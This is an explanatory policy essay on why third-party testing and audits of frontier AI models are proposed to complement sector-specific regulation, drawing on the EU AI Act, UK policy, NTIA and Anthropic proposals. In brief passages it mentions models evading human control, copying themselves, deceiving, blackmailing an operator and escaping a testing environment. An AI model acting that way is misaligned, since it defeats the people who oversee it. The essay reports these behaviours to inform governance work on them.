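# Why third-party testing and audits of frontier AI models are proposed alongside sector-specific regulation

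## What do sector rules, model tests and audits each examine?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. People can adapt a general-purpose model to many tasks its developer did not choose in advance. In third-party testing, a body that is neither the model's developer nor its customer measures the model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. An audit examines the company more deeply. An independent auditor with access to non-public information checks the developer's claims, systems and practices against a standard. Companies, researchers and lawmakers have proposed adding both to sector-specific regulation, the rules that the authority for one field (such as banking, medicines or aviation) makes and enforces there. Their main reason is that rules covering one field at a time are poorly suited to a model with thousands of uses. It remains unclear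 how much bank supervisors or medicines agencies could learn from model tests that they could not find out themselves, and how much they would still have to examine on their own.

### From developer to deployer

The developer is the company that trains the model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Further training then makes it follow instructions and refuse some requests. The developer pays for this training once for each model, and everything anyone later builds on it starts from the same weights.

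A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell access through an interface for sending requests and receiving answers. Engineers call such a model closed-weight. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone with enough hardware can copy the model, run it and retrain it. In both cases, customers usually adapt the model by writing standing instructions for it, connecting it to their own data and tools, or fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples.

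The deployer is whoever builds the model into a product or service. A bank that uses a frontier model in its customer chat is a deployer, and so is a software firm that sells hospitals a note-taking assistant built on one. One company can be both developer and deployer, and the distinction is not always clear. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) notes that a deployer who fine-tunes a model acts as a downstream developer and can reduce or increase its risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends a model's capabilities, for instance by giving it new tools, but not if it only hosts a service on which customers do their own fine-tuning.

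There is no agreed definition of a frontier model either. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose model or system that is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so their threshold rises as the best models improve. They chose capability because it bears most directly on risk. Legislators have mostly preferred to use the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue, or both, which are easier to measure.

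### Four things a rule can attach to

Anyone drafting an AI rule has to decide what triggers a duty, and that choice largely determines what the examiner looks at.

Sector regulators examine the institutions they supervise, and they examine a model because one of those institutions depends on it. In 2011, for example, the US Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, which is supervisory guidance, not a statute, on the risks of the quantitative models that banks rely on. It called for "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" and for records of testing and validation that independent parties could inspect. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. Its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) cites SR 11-7 as an early case of a regulator managing the risks of AI systems.

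Use-based regulation applies to systems according to what they do, regardless of sector. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, whether the employer is a hospital or a shop. The audit covers only the tool's use in hiring, so if the vendor built the tool on a general-purpose model, the auditor does not examine the model's other abilities.

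Model-level regulation imposes duties that apply to a model regardless of how it is later used. The European Union's AI Act does this in its provisions for general-purpose models. The same law also imposes a use-based duty by providing for conformity assessments of certain high-risk systems before deployment.

Entity-based regulation imposes duties on a company because of what it is. For frontier AI, the duties would apply to companies that develop frontier models, and would cover how a company runs itself as well as its individual products. The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, is a loosely similar example. The Act designates platforms rather than firms, but auditors examine an operator and its systems, and the duty to be audited does not depend on any particular use by a customer.

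### Who runs the check, and what they can see

The same test can carry very different weight depending on who runs it. Developers test their own models before release, and most of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from what developers publish about those tests. A developer may also hire a contractor to design or run tests under its direction. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) mentions that the company, which develops the Claude models, did this with the firm Gryphon Scientific. The contractor brings expertise the developer lacks, but the developer still decides what to measure and how to use the results. Auditing specialists call these two arrangements first-party and second-party checks.

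In a third-party test, an outside evaluator makes those choices. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested frontier models before release. Universities and non-profit laboratories do similar work. In practice, third-party testing is less distinct from contract work than it is on paper. Brundage and colleagues observe that when developers give outside assessors access to non-public material, they do so under one-off contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. The term "third party" is also used loosely. Anthropic's 2024 post includes contractors such as Gryphon among its "third parties", so a developer's statement that third parties have tested its model can describe either arrangement.

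A model test examines the model's output under chosen conditions. An evaluator might give the model tasks that bear on whether it could meaningfully speed up the creation of a biological weapon or carry out a complex cyberattack, then score its responses. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out the most the model can do. A clumsy prompt, or a safeguard that makes the model refuse, can hide an ability that a determined user would find, so a positive finding is stronger evidence than a negative one. Red teaming, in which people attack a model to expose its failures before release, has the same limit. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, a June 2023 submission to NTIA, acknowledges that a red team's failure to extract dangerous information does not show that the model cannot supply it.

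An audit examines the developer as well as its models, though the same organisation may carry out both audits and model tests. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation, which measures or characterises something, from verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as the amount of computation a developer says it used. A frontier AI audit, as they define it, does both and draws on non-public material, including training records, internal test results, board minutes and interviews with staff. An auditor can therefore examine matters that no test of a released model can reveal, such as a powerful model used only inside the company, poor defences against the theft of weights, or managers pressing the safety team to sign off early.

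Audits also differ in how much confidence they can justify, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate this. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, they equated AAL-1 with the best practice at the time and judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

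Two other roles often come up in the policy debate. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside the developer, with ongoing access to its models and staff. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body that a government designates or licenses to assess AI models or systems.

These terms are not fully settled. NTIA found in 2023 that official and academic documents used "assessment" and "audit" without standard definitions. "Assessment" often meant a company's internal review, while "audit" often meant an external check at one point in time. NTIA also counted "black box" probes, which outsiders run without the company's help, as audits. Brundage and colleagues would not count these as frontier AI audits, because the outsiders see only what the public can see.

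### Where the idea came from

Independent checks on automated systems are older than frontier models. Through the 2010s and early 2020s, researchers in algorithm auditing tested hiring tools, online platforms and other decision systems, most often for discrimination. One audit that NTIA cites, by Christo Wilson and colleagues in 2021, tested a hiring-software vendor's claim to satisfy the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a group's selection rate as suspect if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In April 2023 NTIA opened a consultation on AI accountability with 34 questions, which drew more than 1,400 comments. In its reply, Anthropic asked for technically literate third-party auditors and for mandatory external red teaming of advanced systems before release. It added that good outside red teams had to exist first, since nearly all the talent worked in private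 laboratories. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) included independent scrutiny by external experts among its initial safety standards for frontier models. A year later, *From Principles to Rules* (2024) listed external scrutiny, by auditors or independent red teams, among the familiar requirements for frontier AI.

Many commenters in the consultation wanted accountability rules to fit the sector in which a system operates, because identifying and reducing risks in health or finance requires knowledge of those fields. Goodman, principal author of NTIA's final report, accepted this but added that some risks cross sectors and that not every sector authority had the expertise to deal with AI. The report recommended keeping the sector regulators and giving government a cross-sector capacity to support them. It linked this to a "baseline plus" scheme suggested by one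 commenter, in which every model meets a common standard of assurance and riskier models or applications carry extra duties. Among the commenters, Anthropic and the trade-union federation AFL-CIO wanted some form of mandatory checks, while OpenAI and the US Chamber of Commerce favoured voluntary ones. In the fact sheet it issued with the report on March 27, 2024, NTIA (2024) called on federal agencies to require independent audits of high-risk model classes and systems.

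### The proposal of March 2024

Two days earlier, on March 25, Anthropic had published its own proposal, which named no individual authors. It described a robust third-party testing regime as "a good way to complement sector-specific regulation" and as practice for more general policies later. The regime would apply only to a narrow set of the largest and most computationally intensive systems, and the burden of passing would be light enough not to put small companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic also hoped countries could coordinate through shared standards and mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test results.

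Anthropic's proposed regime needs effective, widely trusted tests of how a system behaves and how people might misuse it. It also needs trusted, legitimate third parties who can run those tests and audit the company's own testing procedures. In Anthropic's sketch, a fast automated screen would err on the side of false alarms, and human experts would probably then examine more slowly whatever it flagged. Private firms, universities and governments would share the work. Governments would carry out a small number of legally required tests themselves, especially where national security is at stake, because some of the relevant knowledge is classified.

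Anthropic expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement for deploying AI models widely, but it did not ask legislators to impose one immediately. It argued that nobody yet knew which standards would work, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype and gather evidence. Such an arrangement is a trial regime, in which companies undergo testing or auditing voluntarily, partly to find out what a legal requirement should contain.

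Anthropic proposed the testing regime and would be subject to it, but it is unclear whether the company would benefit overall. Testing would cost Anthropic money and might delay its products. But expensive tests would burden smaller rivals more, and a developer that helps design the tests may end up with tests that suit it. Anthropic raised both dangers itself and called the second regulatory capture. In its post, it says outright that it is "not an impartial actor" only when discussing the release of open-weight models, which compete with the closed models it sells.

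Brundage and colleagues propose much the same division of labour. They argue that improvements to a model carry over to the many applications built on it, and that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They also say that such audits must be layered with sector-specific risk management and with checks on each deployment in high-risk settings. Several of them work for organisations that test models or promote auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, and would have more work if the proposal were widely adopted.

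As of late 2026, leading developers let outside evaluators examine some of their models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. Legislators in Europe and some American states have begun to set legal requirements for frontier models and their developers, some of which have not yet taken effect.

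## Why do general-purpose models fit poorly into regulation by sector and use?

Regulation by sector or use starts from a product's known purpose. A medicines agency asks what a drug treats, and a bank supervisor asks what a lending tool decides. Nobody can fully know what a general-purpose model will be used for before it has customers. In its 2024 proposal for third-party testing, Anthropic therefore argued that frontier systems "don't neatly fit into the use-case and sector-specific frameworks of today".

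That argument combines five claims. Developers cannot list a model's uses in advance. Products built on the model inherit its weaknesses. Some of the worst harms fall outside every sector. Deployers and sector regulators lack the access and skill to test the model. Harm can begin during training or internal use, before anyone has sold a product. Each claim needs to be judged separately, because someone who doubts that AI will ever help anyone build a weapon can still accept that a hospital's software inherits the weaknesses of the model it is built on.

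### One model, three users

Suppose a developer sells access to one frontier model through an online interface, and three customers in the EU use it. A hospital has bought a software firm's assistant, which summarises patients' records for doctors. A bank has built a tool that reads loan applications and drafts an assessment for its lending staff. The third customer is an attacker who has opened an account under a false name and wants help breaking into a company's network. The hospital's assistant and the bank's tool have different instructions and data, but every answer comes from the same model's weights.

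Suppose the model tends to misread text by people writing in their second language. The hospital's summary omits a symptom, and the bank sees an applicant's income as less certain than it is. Existing law gives regulators some view of both uses. The EU's AI Act (Council of the EU, 2024) opens with numbered explanations called recitals. Under recital 124, if the hospital's assistant is a high-risk system covered by product-safety law, the check that law already requires should also cover the AI Act's requirements. Under recital 96, a bank should assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before deploying certain high-risk systems, and notify the national authority that oversees such products.

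Each authority might find the second-language flaw in its own field without necessarily knowing that the other had found it too. Neither the hospital nor the bank could remove the flaw from the model's weights. The table shows how this flaw and four other failures would look if only sector and use-based rules existed.

| Failure | Who could notice it | Who could correct it at the source |
|---|---|---|
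| Doctors approve summaries without reading them | Hospital and health regulator | Hospital |
| The bank connects its tool to outdated income data | Bank and bank supervisor | Bank |
| The model misreads second-language text | Health regulator and bank supervisor, separately | Developer |
| The model helps the attacker plan a break-in | No sector regulator; police might investigate afterwards | Developer |
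| The model damages an outside system during a test before release | No sector regulator, since no regulated product exists yet | Developer |

Regulating by sector and use can duplicate some tests and leave others undone. The developer, the hospital's supplier and the bank may all test the same model for second-language errors, invented facts and a tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document. Sharing one good set of results would save work, though the hospital would still have to find out whether its doctors read the summaries. Neither the hospital nor the bank has any reason to test whether the model helps with break-ins, so unless the developer does, possibly nobody will.

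### Unlisted uses and inherited flaws

Anthropic calls Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude "everything machines". Developers can predict the popular uses and forbid others in their terms of service, but customers can still use the models in ways developers did not predict. Developers also may not know everything a model can do. The UK government's February 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, acknowledged that developers do not always know which capabilities a model may show before they test it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act says that people might understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, or "when deployers interact with the model".

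Anthropic points to food, medicine, cars and aerospace as industries where safety testing is already normal, but testers in those industries know roughly what the product is for. A drug company asks to sell a drug for named conditions, and the agency weighs benefits against risks for those conditions. A model developer has no comparable list of uses to submit. The claim that general-purpose models fit poorly into regulation by sector and use has the firmest support of the five, since it follows almost directly from what "general-purpose" means and doesn't depend on predicting a disaster. The UK government's view that powerful but specialised systems were more likely to fall within an existing regulator's remit also supports the claim. It suggests that at least part of the misfit comes from a model's generality and would not arise from its power alone.

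But unlisted uses are mainly a problem for regulating the developer. The hospital and the bank know what they use the model for, and their regulators can question them about it. That might be enough if their products shared only a supplier.

Anthropic says that a downstream system "always inherits some of the capabilities and weaknesses" of the frontier system it is built on. The UK government gave the example of a model that supports automated processes in both healthcare and recruitment. If the model's outputs are biased and nobody corrects the bias, both services may discriminate. When hospitals and banks buy from unrelated suppliers, their errors are at least partly independent, but a shared model can make them fail in the same way, and perhaps at the same time if the developer releases a faulty update.

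The word "some" in Anthropic's sentence matters because measures taken in a product can hide or reduce a model's weakness, and careless ones can make it worse. The hospital's supplier could make the assistant show the original passage beside each summary. The bank could require a person to read every second-language application, or fine-tune the model on examples of them if the developer allows it. The hospital can therefore learn about a hazard from a test of the model, but not how often its own assistant will fail. Neither Anthropic nor the UK government measured how often products inherit flaws from models. They reasoned from how the products are made, which is good evidence that inheritance happens but poor evidence of its extent.

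When a product inherits a flaw from the model it is built on, it is also hard to say who should be liable for the harm. In a fictional example from the UK government, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool that a British supplier built on a foreign company's foundation model (another term for a general-purpose model). The model's training data reflected past bias in hiring, and the tool rejects a suitable candidate. The government wrote that it can be hard under equality law to hold anyone liable except the end deployer, here the accountancy firm. The company that trained the model may be best able to fix the problem but have the least legal reason to do so.

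### Harms outside every sector

Rules for deployers rely on the deployer being identifiable and having something to lose, such as a licence. They therefore do little to stop an anonymous attacker from using a model to cause harm, since the attacker has no licence and files no reports with a supervisor.

Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act lists several dangers of this kind, including models that lower the barriers to developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that help people find and exploit software weaknesses. It also covers failures of control, such as a model copying itself or interfering with critical infrastructure. In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

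Some authorities already deal with these harms. Breaking into a network is a crime whether or not the intruder used a model. The UK government's response also described a biological security strategy, plans to screen orders for synthetic DNA, cyber-security guidance and minimum security requirements for connected consumer devices. Each of these measures acts on the criminal, the materials or the target. None gives an authority the job of finding out how much a particular model would help someone cause harm, or the power to make its developer reduce that help.

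Existing authorities may also be able to do more than they do now. In 2024 California's governor asked a group of academics for advice on frontier models. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) proposed a system for reporting harms after deployment. They expected existing authorities to be able to act on some reports without new AI-specific powers, and recommended reviewing those authorities' powers to find where new ones were needed. Until someone has done that review for a given country, any estimate of the gap in its authorities' powers is partly a guess.

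The importance of the gap depends on how likely the harms are. Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about the probability of severe and possibly irreversible harm, and the UK government said the same of risks from autonomous systems. Anthropic warned that a model acting autonomously might cause accidents by inserting vulnerabilities into code it was asked to write, or by taking steps in a long task that contradict what its user intended. It admitted that such behaviour is inherently hard to measure, and defended building tests for it as insurance. This is a reasonable justification for spending on tests when the potential loss is very large, but it makes this part of the argument depend much more on forecasts than the part about hospitals and banks.

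### Who has the access and the skill to test?

Lack of access is a separate problem from lack of skill. The bank in the example rents the model through an interface. Its staff can learn a good deal about how the model handles lending by sending it thousands of loan applications and studying the answers. But they normally cannot inspect the training data or the developer's unpublished results, or test a version of the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely establishes the conditions under which a company ran its tests, whether the results generalise, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

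Legislators can reduce this disadvantage without creating a new class of tester. Article 53 of the AI Act obliges developers to give firms that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. Recital 101 explains that these firms need a good understanding of the models to integrate them and to meet their own legal duties. Developers must also prepare technical documentation, including test results, and provide it when the European Commission's AI Office or a national authority asks. Poor access thus results from contracts and laws, which can change, whereas a model's generality is part of the product. Even with documentation, the hospital's supplier still has to trust what the developer wrote.

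The UK government said many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that design and train the most powerful systems, and that deployers might not be well placed to identify, assess or reduce the risks. In the United States, Goodman reached a similar view for NTIA about sector authorities' expertise. Both accounts come from officials describing government in 2024, and governments could add expertise by hiring people.

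The shortage extends well beyond sector regulators. The UK government wrote, "we do not fully understand what the most powerful systems are capable of", and asked its new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to find out. EU legislators faced a shortage among private certifiers. In recital 125, they cited those certifiers' current experience and the different nature of the risks as grounds for limiting third-party checks of high-risk systems not tied to a regulated product. For now, suppliers of these systems mostly check their own, except in biometrics. Bommasani and colleagues go further and describe the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature, with no rigorous science of evaluation.

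A central model tester would therefore start with some of the same gaps in knowledge as a bank supervisor. The case for having one is mostly that a country can more easily build one team that knows how to elicit a model's dangerous abilities than build one in every sector authority, and several authorities could use the team's findings. Health and banking regulators would still have to decide which omissions make a patient summary dangerous and what a lender owes a rejected applicant.

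### Harm before release

A developer may run a model for months before any hospital or bank can buy it. During that time, staff train it, attack it to find weaknesses and perhaps use it to work on the company's own software. Brundage and colleagues warn that harm can arise even if the company never puts the model into an outside product. For example, a thief who copied the weights during this period could run the model without the developer's monitoring, and sector regulators would not yet have a product to inspect.

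EU legislators recognised the problem in the AI Act but dealt with it awkwardly. They wrote in recital 110 that systemic risks "can arise along the entire lifecycle of the model", and Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of models with systemic risk. Yet under recital 97, developers' duties should apply once a model is on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used before then solely for research, development and prototyping. The same recital exempts some purely internal uses, then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

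These passages are hard to reconcile. On one plausible reading, a company that releases a model must account for risks that arose during its development, but a model that never leaves the laboratory may not be subject to those duties at all. The Act does give officials some early warning. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criterion for systemic risk. According to recital 112, developers can know this before training ends because they have to plan their computing resources. The AI Office may therefore learn of a model before the hospital does, but notification does not mean that anyone has tested it.

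When legislators wrote these provisions, the claim about early harm rested largely on reasoning. Incidents during developers' own tests in 2026 have since provided real examples, but estimates of how bad such incidents could become are still forecasts.

Inherited flaws and poor access justify giving hospitals and banks better information about the models they buy, even if nobody ever uses a model to build a weapon, but not delaying a release for national-security tests. Anyone who wants those tests, or wants outsiders inside the company during training, has to defend an estimate of what attackers or uncontrolled models might do.

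### How the EU added duties for models

The EU first drafted its AI Act around uses of AI and had to add rules for models later. The first draft, dated April 21, 2021, came with the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021). *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing in the series "EU Legislation in Progress", describes the draft as focused on "the specific utilisation of AI systems and associated risks". The Commission proposed to ban some AI systems as unacceptable and to allow a wide range of high-risk ones subject to requirements. A lending tool could qualify as high-risk because of its use, but the draft had no separate category for a model that might become a lending tool, a medical assistant or something unforeseen.

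Member states soon noticed that the draft left responsibilities unclear. In comments due that October, Belgium asked whether the user, the developer or the supplier had to remove or reduce a risk (Council of the EU, 2021). It also asked whether the parties could settle this by contract, and warned that they might then transfer all the responsibility to the user.

The first answer was to leave general-purpose systems out of the law's requirements. Slovenia then chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, and on November 29 it circulated a revised text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The draft's duties depended on a system's "intended purpose". A new Article 52a treated general-purpose systems as having none, so selling or using one would not trigger any of the requirements. Open Future's *Slovenian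 presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying recital, which lists speech recognition, question answering and translation among its examples. It also notes that the exclusion would not apply when someone combined such a system with a high-risk application. The exclusion was consistent with a law about uses. In the three-user example, the bank would have had duties for its lending tool, while the developer would have had none for the model.

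Opinion in the Council shifted within six months. On May 17, 2022, member states discussed a French text that defined general-purpose systems and set requirements for them, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. In a note on *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha links the later rules for general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

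By late 2023, the Council of the EU wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, so regulation would still depend on use. The European Parliament wanted requirements for foundation models before anyone built them into a system. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, tried to combine the two approaches in a Council note of November 28, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Spain judged that both sides had the same concerns but were looking at different parts of the supply chain. France, Germany and Italy did not support the Spanish approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

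Spain's compromise also divided enforcement. National authorities would go on supervising AI systems, while the new rules for models would need, in the note's words, "a new more centralised system of oversight and enforcement", run by an AI Office within the Commission. This largely matches the division in the example, with national authorities looking at the bank's lending tool and a central office looking at the model behind it.

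The final law differs from the Spanish draft in several ways that matter for testing. Spain had proposed to presume high-impact capabilities in any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training. Legislators lowered this threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵. They also dropped a second automatic trigger, 10,000 registered business users in the EU, although the Commission can consider the number of users when the Commission itself designates a model. The draft would have required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it by standardised methods, but the final law requires this only for models with systemic risk. However, legislators added "development" to the sources of risk that developers must assess, which in the draft were only release, putting into service and use.

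The resulting rules are in Articles 51 to 55. They call the developer a "provider".

- Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact.
- Article 52 sets out the notification procedure. A developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite meeting the criterion.
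- Article 53 applies to general-purpose models more widely. Besides the documentation already described, developers need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of their training content. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk.
- Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, again with an exception for some open-source models.
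- Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate them, including by attacking them to expose weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Article 55 requires an evaluation of the model but does not say who must carry it out. Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A later code of practice set out when developers should bring in outside evaluators.

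The Act lets the AI Office examine the model's help for the attacker and perhaps the second-language flaw, since recital 110 includes harmful bias among the risks. A lending or medical regulator would miss these failures or see them only in part. The duties on the hospital's assistant and the bank's tool still apply. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the resulting chain into developers of foundation models, companies that fine-tune them, companies that integrate them into products, and deployers. One company can occupy several of these positions, which makes the division of supervision harder to apply.

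In April 2026 that problem was still under negotiation. A mandate from the Council of the EU (2026) listed as still open how the AI Office and national authorities should share powers when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as with a frontier developer's chatbot. The amending law that followed gave the AI Office new enforcement powers and postponed the dates for high-risk systems, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The Act's drafters first organised it by use, but its duties for models took effect before many of its duties for high-risk uses.

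### What the UK government conceded

Under the UK's context-based approach, existing regulators apply common principles to AI in their own fields, and no new authority oversees the technology. In its February 2024 response, the UK government stood by this approach for the large majority of AI systems, because where and how people use AI determines the level of risk. But it made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose AI", its term for models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day.

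The government wrote that no single regulator's responsibilities neatly covered general-purpose systems. Some regulators could already enforce existing law against developers, but the systems had so many possible uses that some risks might still not be addressed effectively. The government said that developers of these systems had the least clear legal responsibilities, and that existing regulation covered the systems least even though they posed some of the greatest potential risks. It concluded that the context-based approach "may miss significant risks" from them and leave their developers unaccountable.

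This is strong evidence that general-purpose models fit poorly into this kind of regulation, because the government was describing a weakness in a policy it had chosen and still defended. It is weaker evidence about how large the risks are, because officials qualified most of these statements with "may" or "could" and gave hypothetical examples of inherited harm.

The government expected every country eventually to want binding rules for such systems. Its preliminary idea was to use both training computation and tests of capability in risky areas to select the few developers the rules would cover. Possible duties included transparency, risk management and corporate governance. But it would legislate only if it found that existing measures were no longer adequate, that existing legal powers could not deal with the risks, and that it could not be confident all the relevant companies would carry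 out voluntary measures effectively. It would also need confidence that new duties would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. It argued that binding rules introduced too early could miss the real risks or quickly go out of date.

In the meantime, the AI Safety Institute would test advanced systems before and after release, using priority access that leading companies had pledged. The government said the institute was not a regulator and would not declare any system safe, since it was unclear whether available methods could support such a verdict. If the institute found a dangerous capability, it would raise it with the developer and work with existing regulators. In the example of the attacker, this adds a competent examiner where there was none before, but one without the power to stop a release.

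The law firm Cooley, in *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, expected any binding requirements to fill gaps in existing regulation and apply to very few organisations. It also expected an official update on developers' duties by the end of 2024. More than two and a half years after the government's response, the UK still has no frontier AI statute, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7, 2026 lists no bill on the subject. A week after that update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

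## Could rules on uses or on companies do the job instead?

Sector rules may leave gaps, but testing models may be a poor way to fill them. Some computer scientists argue that harm depends so much on circumstances that testing the model alone reveals little about safety. Investors and some US lawmakers would rather enforce existing law against people who do harm with AI. Other writers accept that frontier AI needs its own rules, but would apply them to the companies that develop it.

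### Is safety a property of the model?

AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, uses phishing emails as one of its main examples. A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, much as a colleague's email would. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email never sees. The attacker can also withhold anything else that would reveal the email's purpose. To make a model refuse every phishing request, a developer would therefore have to make it refuse to write emails.

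Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern elsewhere. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading framing afterwards. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask about ordinary biology, so the only way to ensure a model never helped would be to make it refuse all bioengineering questions. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question without specifying a context. Defences against misuse therefore have to be mainly outside the model, at the point of attack, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses for phishing.

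The exceptions are outputs that are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the argument mainly to misuse, and think it is weaker for bias and accidents. They think studying models makes sense when the problem is people relying too much on flawed answers. The hospital's second-language problem is closer to these cases than to phishing.

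The argument about refusals is convincing, because a model that receives only one innocent-looking request cannot determine its purpose. But an evaluator can measure a model's capabilities without knowing anyone's intentions. For example, an evaluator can determine whether a model can find a flaw in a widely used program and write working code to exploit it, at least with a stated set of tools and amount of computing time.

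Narayanan and Kapoor want tests of this kind. They propose using red teaming as an early warning, for example of when AI can automate a whole cyberattack, from gathering personal details on social media to hiding the traces. They also want third parties to lead it, because developers have a reason not to look. A developer can train a model to stop giving out dangerous information, but it has no such fix if the model can help with hacking through requests that each look harmless. It would then have to admit to knowingly releasing a hacking tool. Their essay is therefore a reason to reject any verdict that a model is "safe", which the UK's institute also declines to give, and to support independent tests of what models can do.

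Requiring a model to pass a test before release, as Anthropic proposed in 2024, becomes more awkward if more training cannot fix what the test finds. The developer then has to do something else, such as delaying release while defenders prepare, restricting access or watching for suspicious accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect monitoring to work better than refusals, because an analyst can consider hundreds of requests from one account together. The company carries out all these measures, so an evaluator who tested only the model's weights would learn nothing about them.

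A reply from May 2024, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts much of the essay but argues against ruling out any one level, because some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a similar division from a safety engineering perspective. Engineers traditionally assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, which the paper calls "downstream" safety. "Upstream" safety covers concerns beyond any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. The phishing argument is weak for that kind of concern, since no user is hiding the context from the model.

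Part of the disagreement is about how much models help people who want to misuse them. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet and that the hard steps were in the laboratory. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, also from 2024, agreed that a frontier model added relatively little to existing software and internet tools for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, but said that this added help was growing rapidly. Both sides measure risk by comparing what people can do with and without the model. The result can change with every new model, so someone has to keep repeating the comparison.

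### Does existing law already reach harmful uses?

Investors have made the most prominent case for leaving model development unregulated. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault (2025) argues that governments have long regulated technology by its use. They punish people who attack someone with a hammer but make no special rules for manufacturing hammers. Likewise, they imposed no regulatory duties on the internet's basic protocols and applied the law to users and applications. Fraud and discrimination are illegal with or without AI, so Perault would spend money on enforcement, including technical training for prosecutors.

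The International Center for Law and Economics asked federal officials to clarify how existing statutes apply to AI, and asked Congress to override conflicting state laws on how companies design and train models. In February 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, argued for sector-by-sector oversight. He says in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Bipartisan Sector by Sector AI Regulation Is the Way Forward* that a model could be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and "completely benign" in a video game.

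Obernolte's example is a good reason to keep medical regulators in charge of pacemakers, and Perault is right that a bank needs no new AI law to be liable for discriminating. The hammer analogy is weaker because everyone knows what a hammer can do, whereas developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Governments have also regulated some products without waiting to see how people use them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that US drug regulation applies to each drug individually.

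Enforcement also comes after the harm. That may be tolerable for fraud, where a court can order repayment, but no court could undo an epidemic. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangers, such as a tendency to deceive, can arise during training, and that users can rarely detect or correct them. A user might even be the victim, for instance if a system blackmailed the person operating it. A rule on uses also hardly applies when there is no customer. In July 2026, Representative Erin Houchin cited an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

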